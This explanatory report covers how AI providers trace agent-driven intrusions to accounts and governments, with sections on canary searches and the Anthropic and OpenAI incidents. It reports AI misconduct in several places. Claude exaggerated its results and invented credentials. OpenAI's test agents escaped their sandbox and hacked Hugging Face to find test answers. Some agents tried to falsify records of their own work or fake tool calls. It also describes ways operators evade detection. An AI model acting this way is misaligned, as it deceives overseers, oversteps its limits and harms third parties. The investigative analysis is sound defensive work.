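Chocron and colleagues point out that a provider sees only what passes between the operator's program and the model. In the shipping example, a login confirmation would suggest that the agent had entered the file server, but the company's logs would be much stronger evidence.

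The operator's program can also rewrite text before sending it. It might replace the shipping company's name with "client A" and real addresses with invented ones, then restore the originals in the model's replies. The provider would have a detailed account of an intrusion without knowing whose network it was.

Operators may also do part of the work without the model. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who had Claude build and test a spying program but did not use Claude for live operations, so the conversations could not show how the user later deployed it. Others use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider has a record of that use. The absence of theft from a provider's records is therefore weak evidence that no theft took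 place.

The provider has direct evidence of an action when it runs the tool itself. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers run code in containers, which are temporary, isolated workspaces on its own machines. It deletes the files when a container expires, so this evidence may not last.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

During GTG-1002, Claude wrote organised files listing the services it had discovered, the passwords it had collected, the data it had taken and the progress of each attack. These files are unreliable as a log. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its results before they could use them.

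Investigators also have to check the agent's own reports. Suppose the agent reports that it has the administrator's password for a shipping company's file server. The tool result a few calls earlier may show that the server rejected the password, in which case investigators should trust the result over the report. If the login apparently succeeded, they still need the company's logs to confirm that the server was real and that the operator's program passed on the reply unchanged. An investigator who counted victims from the agent's summaries alone could easily overstate the damage.

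The same weakness can affect the investigation itself. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from this campaign, and the company gives no error rate for that analysis. It would be sensible for a person to trace every important finding back to the original calls, particularly before anyone uses it to accuse a government.

### Two undergraduates in Hunan

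Anthropic came unusually close to identifying individuals in GTG-10007, its label for the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. Anthropic thinks the operators probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering at a Hunan university. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin.

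People often reveal this kind of detail when they ask a chatbot for help with coursework or a job application, and a victim's logs would be unlikely to contain it. But Anthropic does not explain how it learned these facts, and it does not name the students or their university. The identification is specific enough to be plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic gives no personal details about the group's other operators.

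The group targeted about fifty organisations, took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. It ran several lines of work in parallel, using shared tools and servers. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from public sources, including US military and government websites. Another program summarised and scored it in the style of an intelligence report, then sent the digests to a distribution portal.

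This collection, which Anthropic says matched state intelligence priorities, is the main evidence of a state link. The group also scanned foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia, and a distribution portal suggests that the digests had intended readers. But Anthropic does not identify any readers or name an agency that ordered or paid for the work, and it gives no confidence level for a government connection. It was more explicit about two other Chinese groups in the same publication, judging with low confidence that one was a contractor for state security and with medium confidence that the other was a contractor with government clients.

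Some of the evidence doesn't fit a foreign intelligence operation well. The AI agents worked against targets around the world, but the human operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. Those victims might interest a domestic security agency, but they might also interest data thieves or students who wanted to practise. The internship and the job interview connect one student to the security industry, but they don't show a connection to the government.

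The public evidence therefore supports a fairly specific claim about two people but only a suggestion about the state. A contract, a payment or a message assigning the work could settle the question. Anthropic would have such evidence only if an operator had put it into a conversation with Claude. Otherwise, it would have to come from a bank, an informant or an intercepted message.

### How long the evidence lasts

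Providers delete most ordinary business content within two months. The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's API documentation, Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, and Google's rules for AI models on Google Cloud.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | If automated systems flag the activity | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
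| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Zero-retention contracts for most models |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Zero retention for approved customers |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | None listed |
| Google Cloud | No abuse log for most models | Prompts up to 90 days | Some contracts exempt customers, and others can ask to opt out |

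Consumer accounts differ because users can keep their conversations. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. OpenAI follows the same 30-day rule for several of its ChatGPT business plans. Either company can be legally required to keep material longer.

These periods are short compared with the six months or more that Unit 42 usually watches a cluster. If a company discovers a theft after three months and the provider's systems never flagged it, the provider may already have deleted the prompts and results.

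Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI separates account details, billing information and usage statistics from this content, so an investigator may still be able to learn who paid and how heavily they used the service, but the instructions and stolen files would be missing. These contracts are meant for customers such as banks and hospitals, but others can exploit them. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and found that the platform had used a zero-retention service to hide the virologists' requests.

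Anthropic has since restricted such contracts for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its stated reason is that some misuse, such as state espionage, becomes visible only across many requests. If a customer uses these models through Amazon or Google, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's systems, so an investigator may have to start there. Google also requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it share the data with Anthropic.

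OpenAI has tried to look for patterns across requests while keeping zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine it there and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share the content with OpenAI, and an honest company whose API key was stolen would want to do so. But if the customer is the intruder, the intruder controls the only full copy of the evidence.

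OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it says it will notify the customer in writing first. An intruder could read that notice as a warning to leave.

### From an automated flag to a ban

Providers cannot read every conversation with a popular model, so they use classifiers, automated systems that score text for signs of misuse. A high score can lead to human review. At Google, authorised employees examine flagged content from the Gemini API and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. Anthropic says that its staff cannot, by default, read the retained conversations of customers affected by its new retention rule. A small group of approved reviewers can get access after a flag, and the system records each use of that access in a log that they cannot change.

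A classifier that examines one request at a time can easily miss an intrusion. GTG-1002's software divided its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. Once investigators have one suspicious account, they can look for others that share its network addresses, tools or targets. Outside tips can also start an investigation, as when Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about suspicious activity.

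The provider then has to decide when to ban the accounts. Delay can seriously harm victims. In one case Anthropic describes, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But if the provider bans the accounts immediately, the operator will know that somebody has noticed and can abandon the email addresses and servers that investigators were about to trace. The provider also receives no more instructions from those accounts. It will keep flagged content for a while, but may delete records from undiscovered connected accounts on its normal schedule.

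Over ten days, Anthropic mapped GTG-1002's operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It does not say what the intruders took during that time or what evidence it lost by banning accounts early, so it is hard to judge whether this was the right compromise between stopping the intruders and gathering evidence.

The virology platform case shows that an investigation can continue after a ban. The operator regained access within days, and Anthropic learned more from the new activity. The operator was changing the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and the research had progressed beyond a funding application. Anthropic was fortunate to see the operator return and to recognise the new accounts.

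A provider can also demand proof of identity before deciding whether to ban an account. Anthropic does this for some suspicious accounts and bans users who fail the check. An intruder who complies may hand over useful evidence, but the documents could be somebody else's. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies had automated ways to pass identity checks on other services and captured documents from people completing genuine checks.

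Whether a provider should ban an account immediately or keep observing it depends on how quickly the operation is doing harm. Extortionists may need only a few hours to steal what they want, so an immediate ban and a warning to the victim matter more than better evidence. The case for a few days of observation is stronger when an espionage campaign is spread over many accounts, as long as the provider warns the targets and preserves what it has already found.

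## Matching an intrusion to a provider account

The victim of an intrusion can rarely tell a provider which account to investigate. Chocron and colleagues point out that the traces on the victim's network don't identify a session with an AI model, or even the company that hosts the model, while the provider can connect sessions to accounts but not to a particular break-in. If the shipping company reported that an agent opened its file server at 2:10 on Saturday morning, the provider would still have to find that agent among all the sessions running at the time.

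Investigators can close this gap by hand. Chocron and colleagues accept that platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders are enough to solve individual cases. They worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several companies, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. Two companies did close the gap by hand in July 2026, with some luck.

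### Two companies investigate one intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents appeared to run on software made for security research. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a provider's model tricked into helping, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

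Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the intruder's control scripts had "_c2" in their names, short for "command and control". A real attacker would have little reason to label scripts so openly, but people do it in hacking exercises. These clues can suggest what kind of operation it was, but they don't identify the provider account behind it.

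The intruder turned out to be a group of agents running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. The summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the campaign from 9 to 13 July.

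OpenAI therefore already had evidence of the intrusion in its own systems when Hugging Face disclosed it, but nobody at OpenAI had made the connection. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which at that point had no apparent link to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff discovered that the agents had been keeping files in somebody's account on another company's storage service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

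Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the network name of a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test environment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, concludes from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI realised it was responsible through this exchange. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was evaluating had carried out the intrusion.

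The credentials alone were not conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a connection possible. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, but an impostor could have planted it. The storage account was stronger evidence because both companies had found it independently, and OpenAI could then check the match against its own records of what the agents had done. To fake all this, an impostor would have had to plant consistent evidence at both companies.

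Most victims will not have the advantages Hugging Face had. OpenAI was the operator as well as the provider, so it had logs from the machines the agents ran on and did not have to search a customer's data. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside system the agents had hijacked and used as a base. Both companies were willing to cooperate. Even so, nine days passed between the first disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, on 11 July, and the exchange on 20 July. OpenAI's search also began with the agents' later activity on its own network, and the match might have taken much longer without it.

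SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because a story about a dangerously capable model can make its maker look good. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI later had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and that a team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days reconstructing what the agents had done. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, METR also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own work to hide what they had done, and that a few worked out how to fake tool calls. An agent may therefore try to falsify the provider's record, which is another reason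 for investigators to compare it with the victim's.

### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier, a security writer, argues that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis." He is probably right, mainly because evidence would have been missing.

If the provider had been Chinese, Hugging Face would have had the network name of a Chinese AI company's server and a record of an intruder that took credentials and, by OpenAI's account, four private code repositories. That would have looked like industrial espionage. The provider held most of the evidence that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a Chinese company would have had to volunteer it to a foreign victim. American officials might not have believed the explanation, and they could hardly have counted on being able to send an outside team to check it.

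They might also have assumed, without good evidence, that the Chinese government was behind the company. An experiment that escapes from a company in China is no more evidence of an order from the Chinese government than OpenAI's was of an order from the US government. International law may separately require a state to prevent harm from its territory. If the model were open-weight, its country of origin would be even weaker evidence of who was responsible, because people elsewhere could run it themselves. Hugging Face, for example, investigated the attack by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

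The Chinese reaction to the real incident is only a rough comparison, because the victim was also American and OpenAI had already accepted responsibility. According to ChinaTalk, some Chinese commentators quickly presented the intrusion as another case of dangerous American AI losing control. Others were more cautious and discussed how Chinese organisations should respond to the threat from such models.

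Schneier also asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Knowing that OpenAI's models broke in doesn't settle that question. OpenAI says it did not intend their actions, and a court might have to decide what the company knew and intended.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, Hugging Face would have needed another way to find out whose they were. Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. When the agent passes that material to its model, the canary enters the provider's records, where the provider can search for it. The investigator could work for the police, an online platform or a hosting company, but must have an authenticated relationship with the provider so that strangers cannot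 request searches.

An exact-text canary is a distinctive string, such as a random reference code or a file name, that the provider searches for. The search takes little compute and is precise, but the operator's program can defeat it by rewriting the text before sending it. A meaning-based canary is a property that survives a change of wording, such as a web page's purpose, layout or style, and the provider needs a trained classifier to recognise it. A single property is far too common to identify a session, so the investigator plants several and looks for the combination.

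Suppose the shipping company notices an agent working through its servers in a predictable order. A search with meaning-based canaries would go as follows:

1. The investigator lists properties that would look normal on such a server and draws a few at random, for example five out of 28. The operator may know the whole list, but the investigator keeps the draw secret.
2. An AI model works the five properties into pages on a server the agent has not reached yet. If the investigator has guessed the route wrongly, the agent never reads those pages and contributes no evidence.
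3. A monitor on the server records when the agent opens a page. The investigator adds a short margin before and after that time to allow for delays and differences between clocks.
4. The investigator sends the five properties and the time window to each participating provider. The provider checks every session that was active in the window and keeps those that contain at least four of the five. This is an m-of-k rule, where k is the number of planted properties and m is the number the provider must find.
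5. The provider ranks the matching sessions by how many properties it found in each. It can then warn or suspend an account, or give the results to the investigator for further inquiries or legal process.

An investigator who plants properties on many different servers in this way does not need to know exactly when the agent will arrive. The draw has to be secret because an operator who knew the five properties could remove them. Allowing one to be missing helps if the agent shortens a page before sending it to the model. The provider runs the search, so the investigator does not see the text of unrelated sessions. The computation needed depends on how many sessions were active in the window rather than on the size of the whole log.

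The method works only if the investigator catches the agent while it is still at work and the provider has kept the text, which rules out many customers with zero-retention contracts. If the model is self-hosted, there is no provider to ask. Otherwise, the investigator may not know which provider to ask, though decoys like those Pasquini and colleagues tested could narrow the list of candidates.

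### Tests on hacking agents

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on an agent that used Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to attempt 15 hacking exercises on web servers. Each attempt counted as one session. With five planted properties and a threshold of four, the classifier recovered 96.4 per cent of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 3.6 per cent of the unmarked ones.

The second figure comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so it represents about five false matches. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 8 per cent, and even that assumes the sessions are independent, although they all came from the same 15 exercises. The recovery rate may be too high because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find the properties in. The researchers did not run a comparison with equal lengths.

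They also tried to defeat the classifier by rewriting what the agent read. General paraphrasing reduced recovery only from 96.4 to 92.9 per cent. A program that knew the full list of properties and rewrote every one it found reduced recovery to 71.4 per cent. This kind of rewriting makes the agent less effective, because the agent needs some of the same information to do its job. In separate runs, it cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent with six planted properties, and from 31 to 9 per cent with seven. A second copy of the same small model did the rewriting, so an operator with a better model might lose less.

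An operator doesn't have to remove every property on the list to escape a match, because under the four-of-five rule the match fails if two of the five planted properties disappear. Chocron and colleagues give a formula for an operator who always removes the same properties without knowing which ones the investigator drew. It calculates the chance that at least two of the five properties, drawn at random from 28, are among those removed. An operator who removes seven of the 28 escapes about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 84 per cent for one who removes 14.

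A stricter matching rule reduces false matches but makes evasion easier. When the researchers planted seven properties and required all seven for a match, false matches fell to 1.8 per cent and recovery without rewriting was 96.9 per cent. But losing any one of the planted properties prevents a match under this rule, so an operator who removes seven of the 28 would escape about 90 per cent of the time.

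### 360 false matches for one true one

The probability that a matching session is the intruder's depends on how many other sessions the provider searches, and it can be far lower than the 96.4 per cent recovery rate. Suppose 10,000 unmarked sessions and one marked session are active in the time window. At a false-match rate of 3.6 per cent, the search would produce about 360 false matches (10,000 × 0.036) and, most likely, one true match. A matching session picked at random would be the intruder's about 0.3 per cent of the time.

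The ranking helps a little, because sessions with all five properties come above those with four. The number of false matches could be very different, though. The confidence interval runs from about 160 to 790, and a provider's ordinary traffic includes much more than hacking exercises. On general web pages, the same four-of-five rule had a false-match rate of 10.6 per cent, which would mean 1,060 false matches in this example. Almost everyone on such a list would be an innocent customer, so the provider should narrow it considerably before giving names to the police.

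One way to narrow it is to repeat the test with a new random draw. If the false matches are independent, each round removes 96.4 per cent of those that remain:

| Tests passed | Expected false matches | Chance that the true session is still included | Expected share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 13 | 92.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 89.6% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 86.4% | 98% |

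Independence here means that a session that matched by chance in one test is no more likely than any other unmarked session to match in the next. If the same 360 sessions matched every time, repeating the test would not rule any of them out. The last column also assumes that missing the true session in one test does not make missing it in another more likely.

Chocron and colleagues do not claim that the properties occur independently, and their results suggest that they don't. On average, an unmarked hacking session triggered 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5 per cent. If each detector fired independently at that rate, seven chosen in advance would all fire in about 0.003 per cent of unmarked sessions. The measured rate was 1.8 per cent, about 600 times higher. That is only two or three of the 150 sessions, but it suggests that a few sessions triggered most of the detectors at once. A long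 session by a legitimate security tester could easily do that, and would probably match again in the next test.

Large accounts are also more likely to match by chance. An agent may start a new session between tests, so the investigator may have to look for repeated matches across an account rather than within a single session. An innocent business with 50 sessions in the time window would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one false match, even if the sessions were independent. Counting repeated matches without allowing for an account's size would tend to implicate the provider's biggest customers.

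### Searching for a unique string

Matching on an exact string can avoid most of this arithmetic. The researchers planted random identifiers so long that an unrelated session would almost never contain the same one. In the hacking exercises, they recovered every identifier when nothing filtered the text.

The victim may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues count any text as an exact-text canary if it is long enough, the agent has read it, and it is unique in the time window. The shipping company could give the provider the name of an internal file, such as "tariff_annex_rotterdam_v7b.xlsx", and the provider could search for it after the intrusion if it still had the text. Even if one unrelated session in a million contained that name, a search of 10,000 sessions would produce 0.01 false matches on average. A common name such as "passwords.txt" would be of little use.

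File names also survived filtering fairly well. Across 32 placements, 90 per cent reached the model after a program removed strings that looked like tracking codes, and 77 per cent did when the program targeted canaries specifically. The filters also hindered the agent, which solved 46 per cent of the exercises without a filter, 27 per cent with the first and 9 per cent with the second. But a program that swaps real names for invented ones can still defeat an exact search, so a missing string is weak evidence that the provider was not involved.

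A match shows that the string passed through a session, but that session may not be the intruder's. Employees may have used an AI model to work on a file containing the string, or investigators may have pasted the string into one while analysing the attack. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for its investigation, but they refused much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). If Hugging Face had later asked Anthropic to search for strings from the intrusion, the search might have led to Hugging Face's own account. A narrow time window would help exclude such sessions, because the investigators used the models after the intruder had acted.

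Agents can also pass strings to one another. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents posted stolen credentials on an improvised message board, and others working on separate tests used them. A search for one of those credentials could have found many sessions, including some that had nothing to do with stealing it. The provider would have to read the sessions to find out which agent obtained the credential and how.

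The searches could be abused as well. A government could plant an unusual phrase in a banned document and ask providers which users' AI models had read it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties with a legitimate basis, log the requests, and require a review before anyone acts on a match. How well those safeguards work depends on who decides which parties and purposes are legitimate.

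### Agent identifiers and watermarks

Canaries would be less necessary if agents identified themselves. Operators could register their agents in advance, so that an investigator can look up who is responsible for an identifier. Alternatively, an agent could disclose its operator continuously by showing a name or a signed credential to every website it visits. Continuous disclosure identifies the operator immediately but lets every website track them, whereas a register can keep names private until somebody has a reason to look them up. Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol to work without registration or continuous disclosure.

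Identifiers would work best with honest operators. If a company's faulty price-checking agent overwhelmed a website, the website's owner could read the identifier and complain to the company directly, without anyone searching records. But an intruder controls the program that connects to the victim, and can leave the identifier out or use a stolen one. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would still have to recognise an agent that posed as an ordinary browser. Even an honest operator's identifier might have failed in the Hugging Face case, because the agents reached their target through other people's accounts and machines.

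A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. In a common design, software divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. A detector that can reconstruct the lists then checks whether a text has more green words than chance would produce. Paraphrasing can destroy the pattern. If the pattern survives, it indicates which model wrote the text, but it doesn't identify the account, because every customer of that model receives text with the same kind of pattern. A model fingerprint, which identifies a model by its answers to chosen questions or by a signal in its parameters, doesn't identify the account either.

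Only the provider's records connect a session to an account, so the provider needs something from the victim's side that it can look up in those records. A canary works because it enters the agent's input, which the provider records. A watermark, by contrast, travels from the model to the victim.

A provider could in principle give each account its own watermark. It would then have to test text from the intrusion against every account's pattern, which again risks false matches. With ten million accounts and a false-match rate of one in a million per account, ten innocent accounts would match on average. An intruder's commands are also often too short to hold a reliable statistical pattern, and the victim may never see the longer texts in which the model planned the attack.

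## From an account to a government: a Chinese and a Russian case

After a provider finds the account behind an intrusion, it still has to work out who was using it and whether that person worked for a government. Anthropic has linked some accounts to governments, and two of its cases show how much the public evidence for such a claim can vary. In November 2025 it attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2026 it linked another campaign, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for APT29, which the US and UK governments have attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Outsiders can check the Russian claim more easily, mainly because other investigators were already studying the group.

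### What Anthropic published about GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published a 13-page report on it on 13 November. The operators had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

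The report describes in some detail how the operation worked, but contains very little about who ran it. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without naming an agency or giving its reasons. It describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and has some evidence that the group passed its access to victims' networks to other teams after collecting what it wanted. An intelligence service with separate departments might do that, but so might a criminal who sells access. The tools don't help identify the group either, because most were free programs that security testers use every day, and the custom software mainly connected Claude to them. A reader with only this report could not tell whether the group was Chinese or a competent group from somewhere else.

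Anthropic has also varied in how firmly it states the attribution. The full report presents it as fact, while Anthropic's shorter announcement calls it an assessment made "with high confidence". In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls the same campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity. These descriptions are compatible, because a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong, but someone who read only the full report would think the matter more settled than someone who read only the later one. Anthropic gives no reason for the softer wording, which may just be loose drafting.

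Anthropic's announcement first put the peak rate at thousands of requests per second. On 14 November the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error had no bearing on who was responsible, but it concerned a basic fact from the company's own logs, which outsiders could not check.

### What Klein told CyberScoop

Most of the public evidence for a Chinese connection comes from an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. The targets also closely matched the likely aims of China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from 9am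 to 6pm, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest of these clues. If the operators had used a server that only an earlier Chinese group controlled, the overlap would be hard to explain as a coincidence. A shared commercial VPN address would mean much less. Klein did not describe the overlap or name the earlier groups. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, particularly when Claude chose many of the technical steps.

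The choice of targets is hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic published only broad categories of victim and many governments would like to read the files of technology companies and foreign ministries. Anthropic itself could see which organisations the operators named and what Claude looked for once it had access. A search for one country's negotiating position, for example, would narrow the list of suspects far more than knowing only that a victim was a government agency.

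The working hours come directly from the provider's records. They are more useful here than in a fully automated operation, because people made the main decisions. Regular weekends off suggest employees with a normal working week, but they could work for a private company as well as a government. CyberScoop treats the schedule as smaller, circumstantial evidence, and does not give the time zone or name the holiday. Even if the hours matched office hours in Beijing, they would also match those in Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia.

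Klein thought the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. People had to build the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. This suggests a group with some money and skill, but not necessarily a government, since many private security companies have ten competent employees.

The undisclosed material might be decisive, and Anthropic could have good reasons for withholding it, such as protecting its detection methods or a source at another company. Readers who trust Anthropic's judgement can reasonably give the material some weight, but they are relying on the company's reputation rather than on evidence they can check.

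### The dispute over the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, where the model had made things up and how often people had to intervene. CyberScoop quotes both. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender objected that Anthropic had not provided evidence that others could verify.

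These critics mostly asked how much the AI had done and how defenders could use the report, rather than whether China was responsible. But the missing indicators also matter for attribution. With server addresses and file hashes, other companies could have searched their own records for the same infrastructure and tested Klein's claim that it overlapped with earlier Chinese operations.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the criticism, because some of those organisations probably have the data to check the claim. Nobody else benefits unless one of them publishes its findings, and CyberScoop quotes no recipient who had checked the attribution.

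The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), which reprints a New York Times article, points out that Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. It also quotes Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who said on 14 November that he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, but objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Investigators can learn almost nothing from the denial, because the ministry would probably have issued one whether or not a Chinese agency was involved. However, the complaint about evidence was a fair description of the published report.

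Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built something in-house, and that large American AI companies were likely to detect misuse of their models. She concluded that the group "did want to be seen", perhaps to show the US government what China's hackers could do.

A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the operators accepted the risk of discovery. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that speed and scale benefit intruders who care more about "hacking everything" than about staying hidden. A group can be indifferent to discovery without wanting publicity. Anthropic's later cases also weaken Saade's premise, because Russian spies, extortionists and a lone activist used Claude too, and they probably weren't all sending messages to Washington. If she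 is right, though, the schedule is weaker evidence, because operators who expect a provider to study their activity can choose which hours it sees.

### Three clues and one calendar

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability if the second is true. Suppose investigators are comparing "a Chinese state-sponsored group did it" with "somebody else did it". If 90 per cent of Chinese state-sponsored groups would keep office hours in Beijing time, and 30 per cent of the other plausible suspects would, the ratio for that clue is 3. These numbers are invented to help show how clues combine.

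Suppose too that the holiday pause and the choice of targets each have a ratio of 3. If the three clues are independent, investigators can multiply the ratios to get 27, then multiply that by the odds they had before seeing the clues. An investigator who initially gave a Chinese state-sponsored group a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would end up with odds of 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent.

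Clues are independent here if, whichever explanation investigators assume is true, learning about one clue does not make another more likely. Office hours and the holiday pause are not independent. If "somebody else" was responsible, logs showing office hours in Beijing time make it much more likely that the culprit was a Chinese company or criminal group, and so more likely that work stopped on a Chinese holiday. Both clues come from the same fact, that the operators lived by the Chinese working calendar.

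If the office hours already made the holiday completely predictable, the pause would add nothing and the combined ratio would be 9. But the pause might add a little, because it makes somewhere like Western Australia less likely, so the middle row of the table gives it a ratio of 1.3.

| What the holiday pause adds | Combined ratio | Odds, starting from 1 to 9 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as an independent clue (3) | 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
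| A little (1.3) | 11.7 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| Nothing (1) | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Counting the calendar twice would therefore turn an even chance into what US intelligence analysts call "likely". The error matters less to someone who already had good reason to suspect China. Someone who started from even odds would reach 96 per cent with a ratio of 27 and 90 per cent with a ratio of 9. Klein's other evidence, such as the overlap in infrastructure, could also have a much higher ratio than 3, but outsiders cannot estimate that ratio without knowing what overlapped.

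Suppose the investigators are satisfied that the operators worked in China and served the state in some way, and want to know whether they were MSS officers or employees of a private contractor. Both would probably work from nine to six and take the same public holidays, so each clue has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Such clues leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. The targets may not help either if the contractor's customer is the MSS. An investigator who thought a contractor twice as likely as an officer before looking at the schedule should still think so afterwards.

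### GTG-20006 and a known group

The Russian campaign had more than 20 targets, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. According to Anthropic, the group copied all the email in accounts at two or more makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

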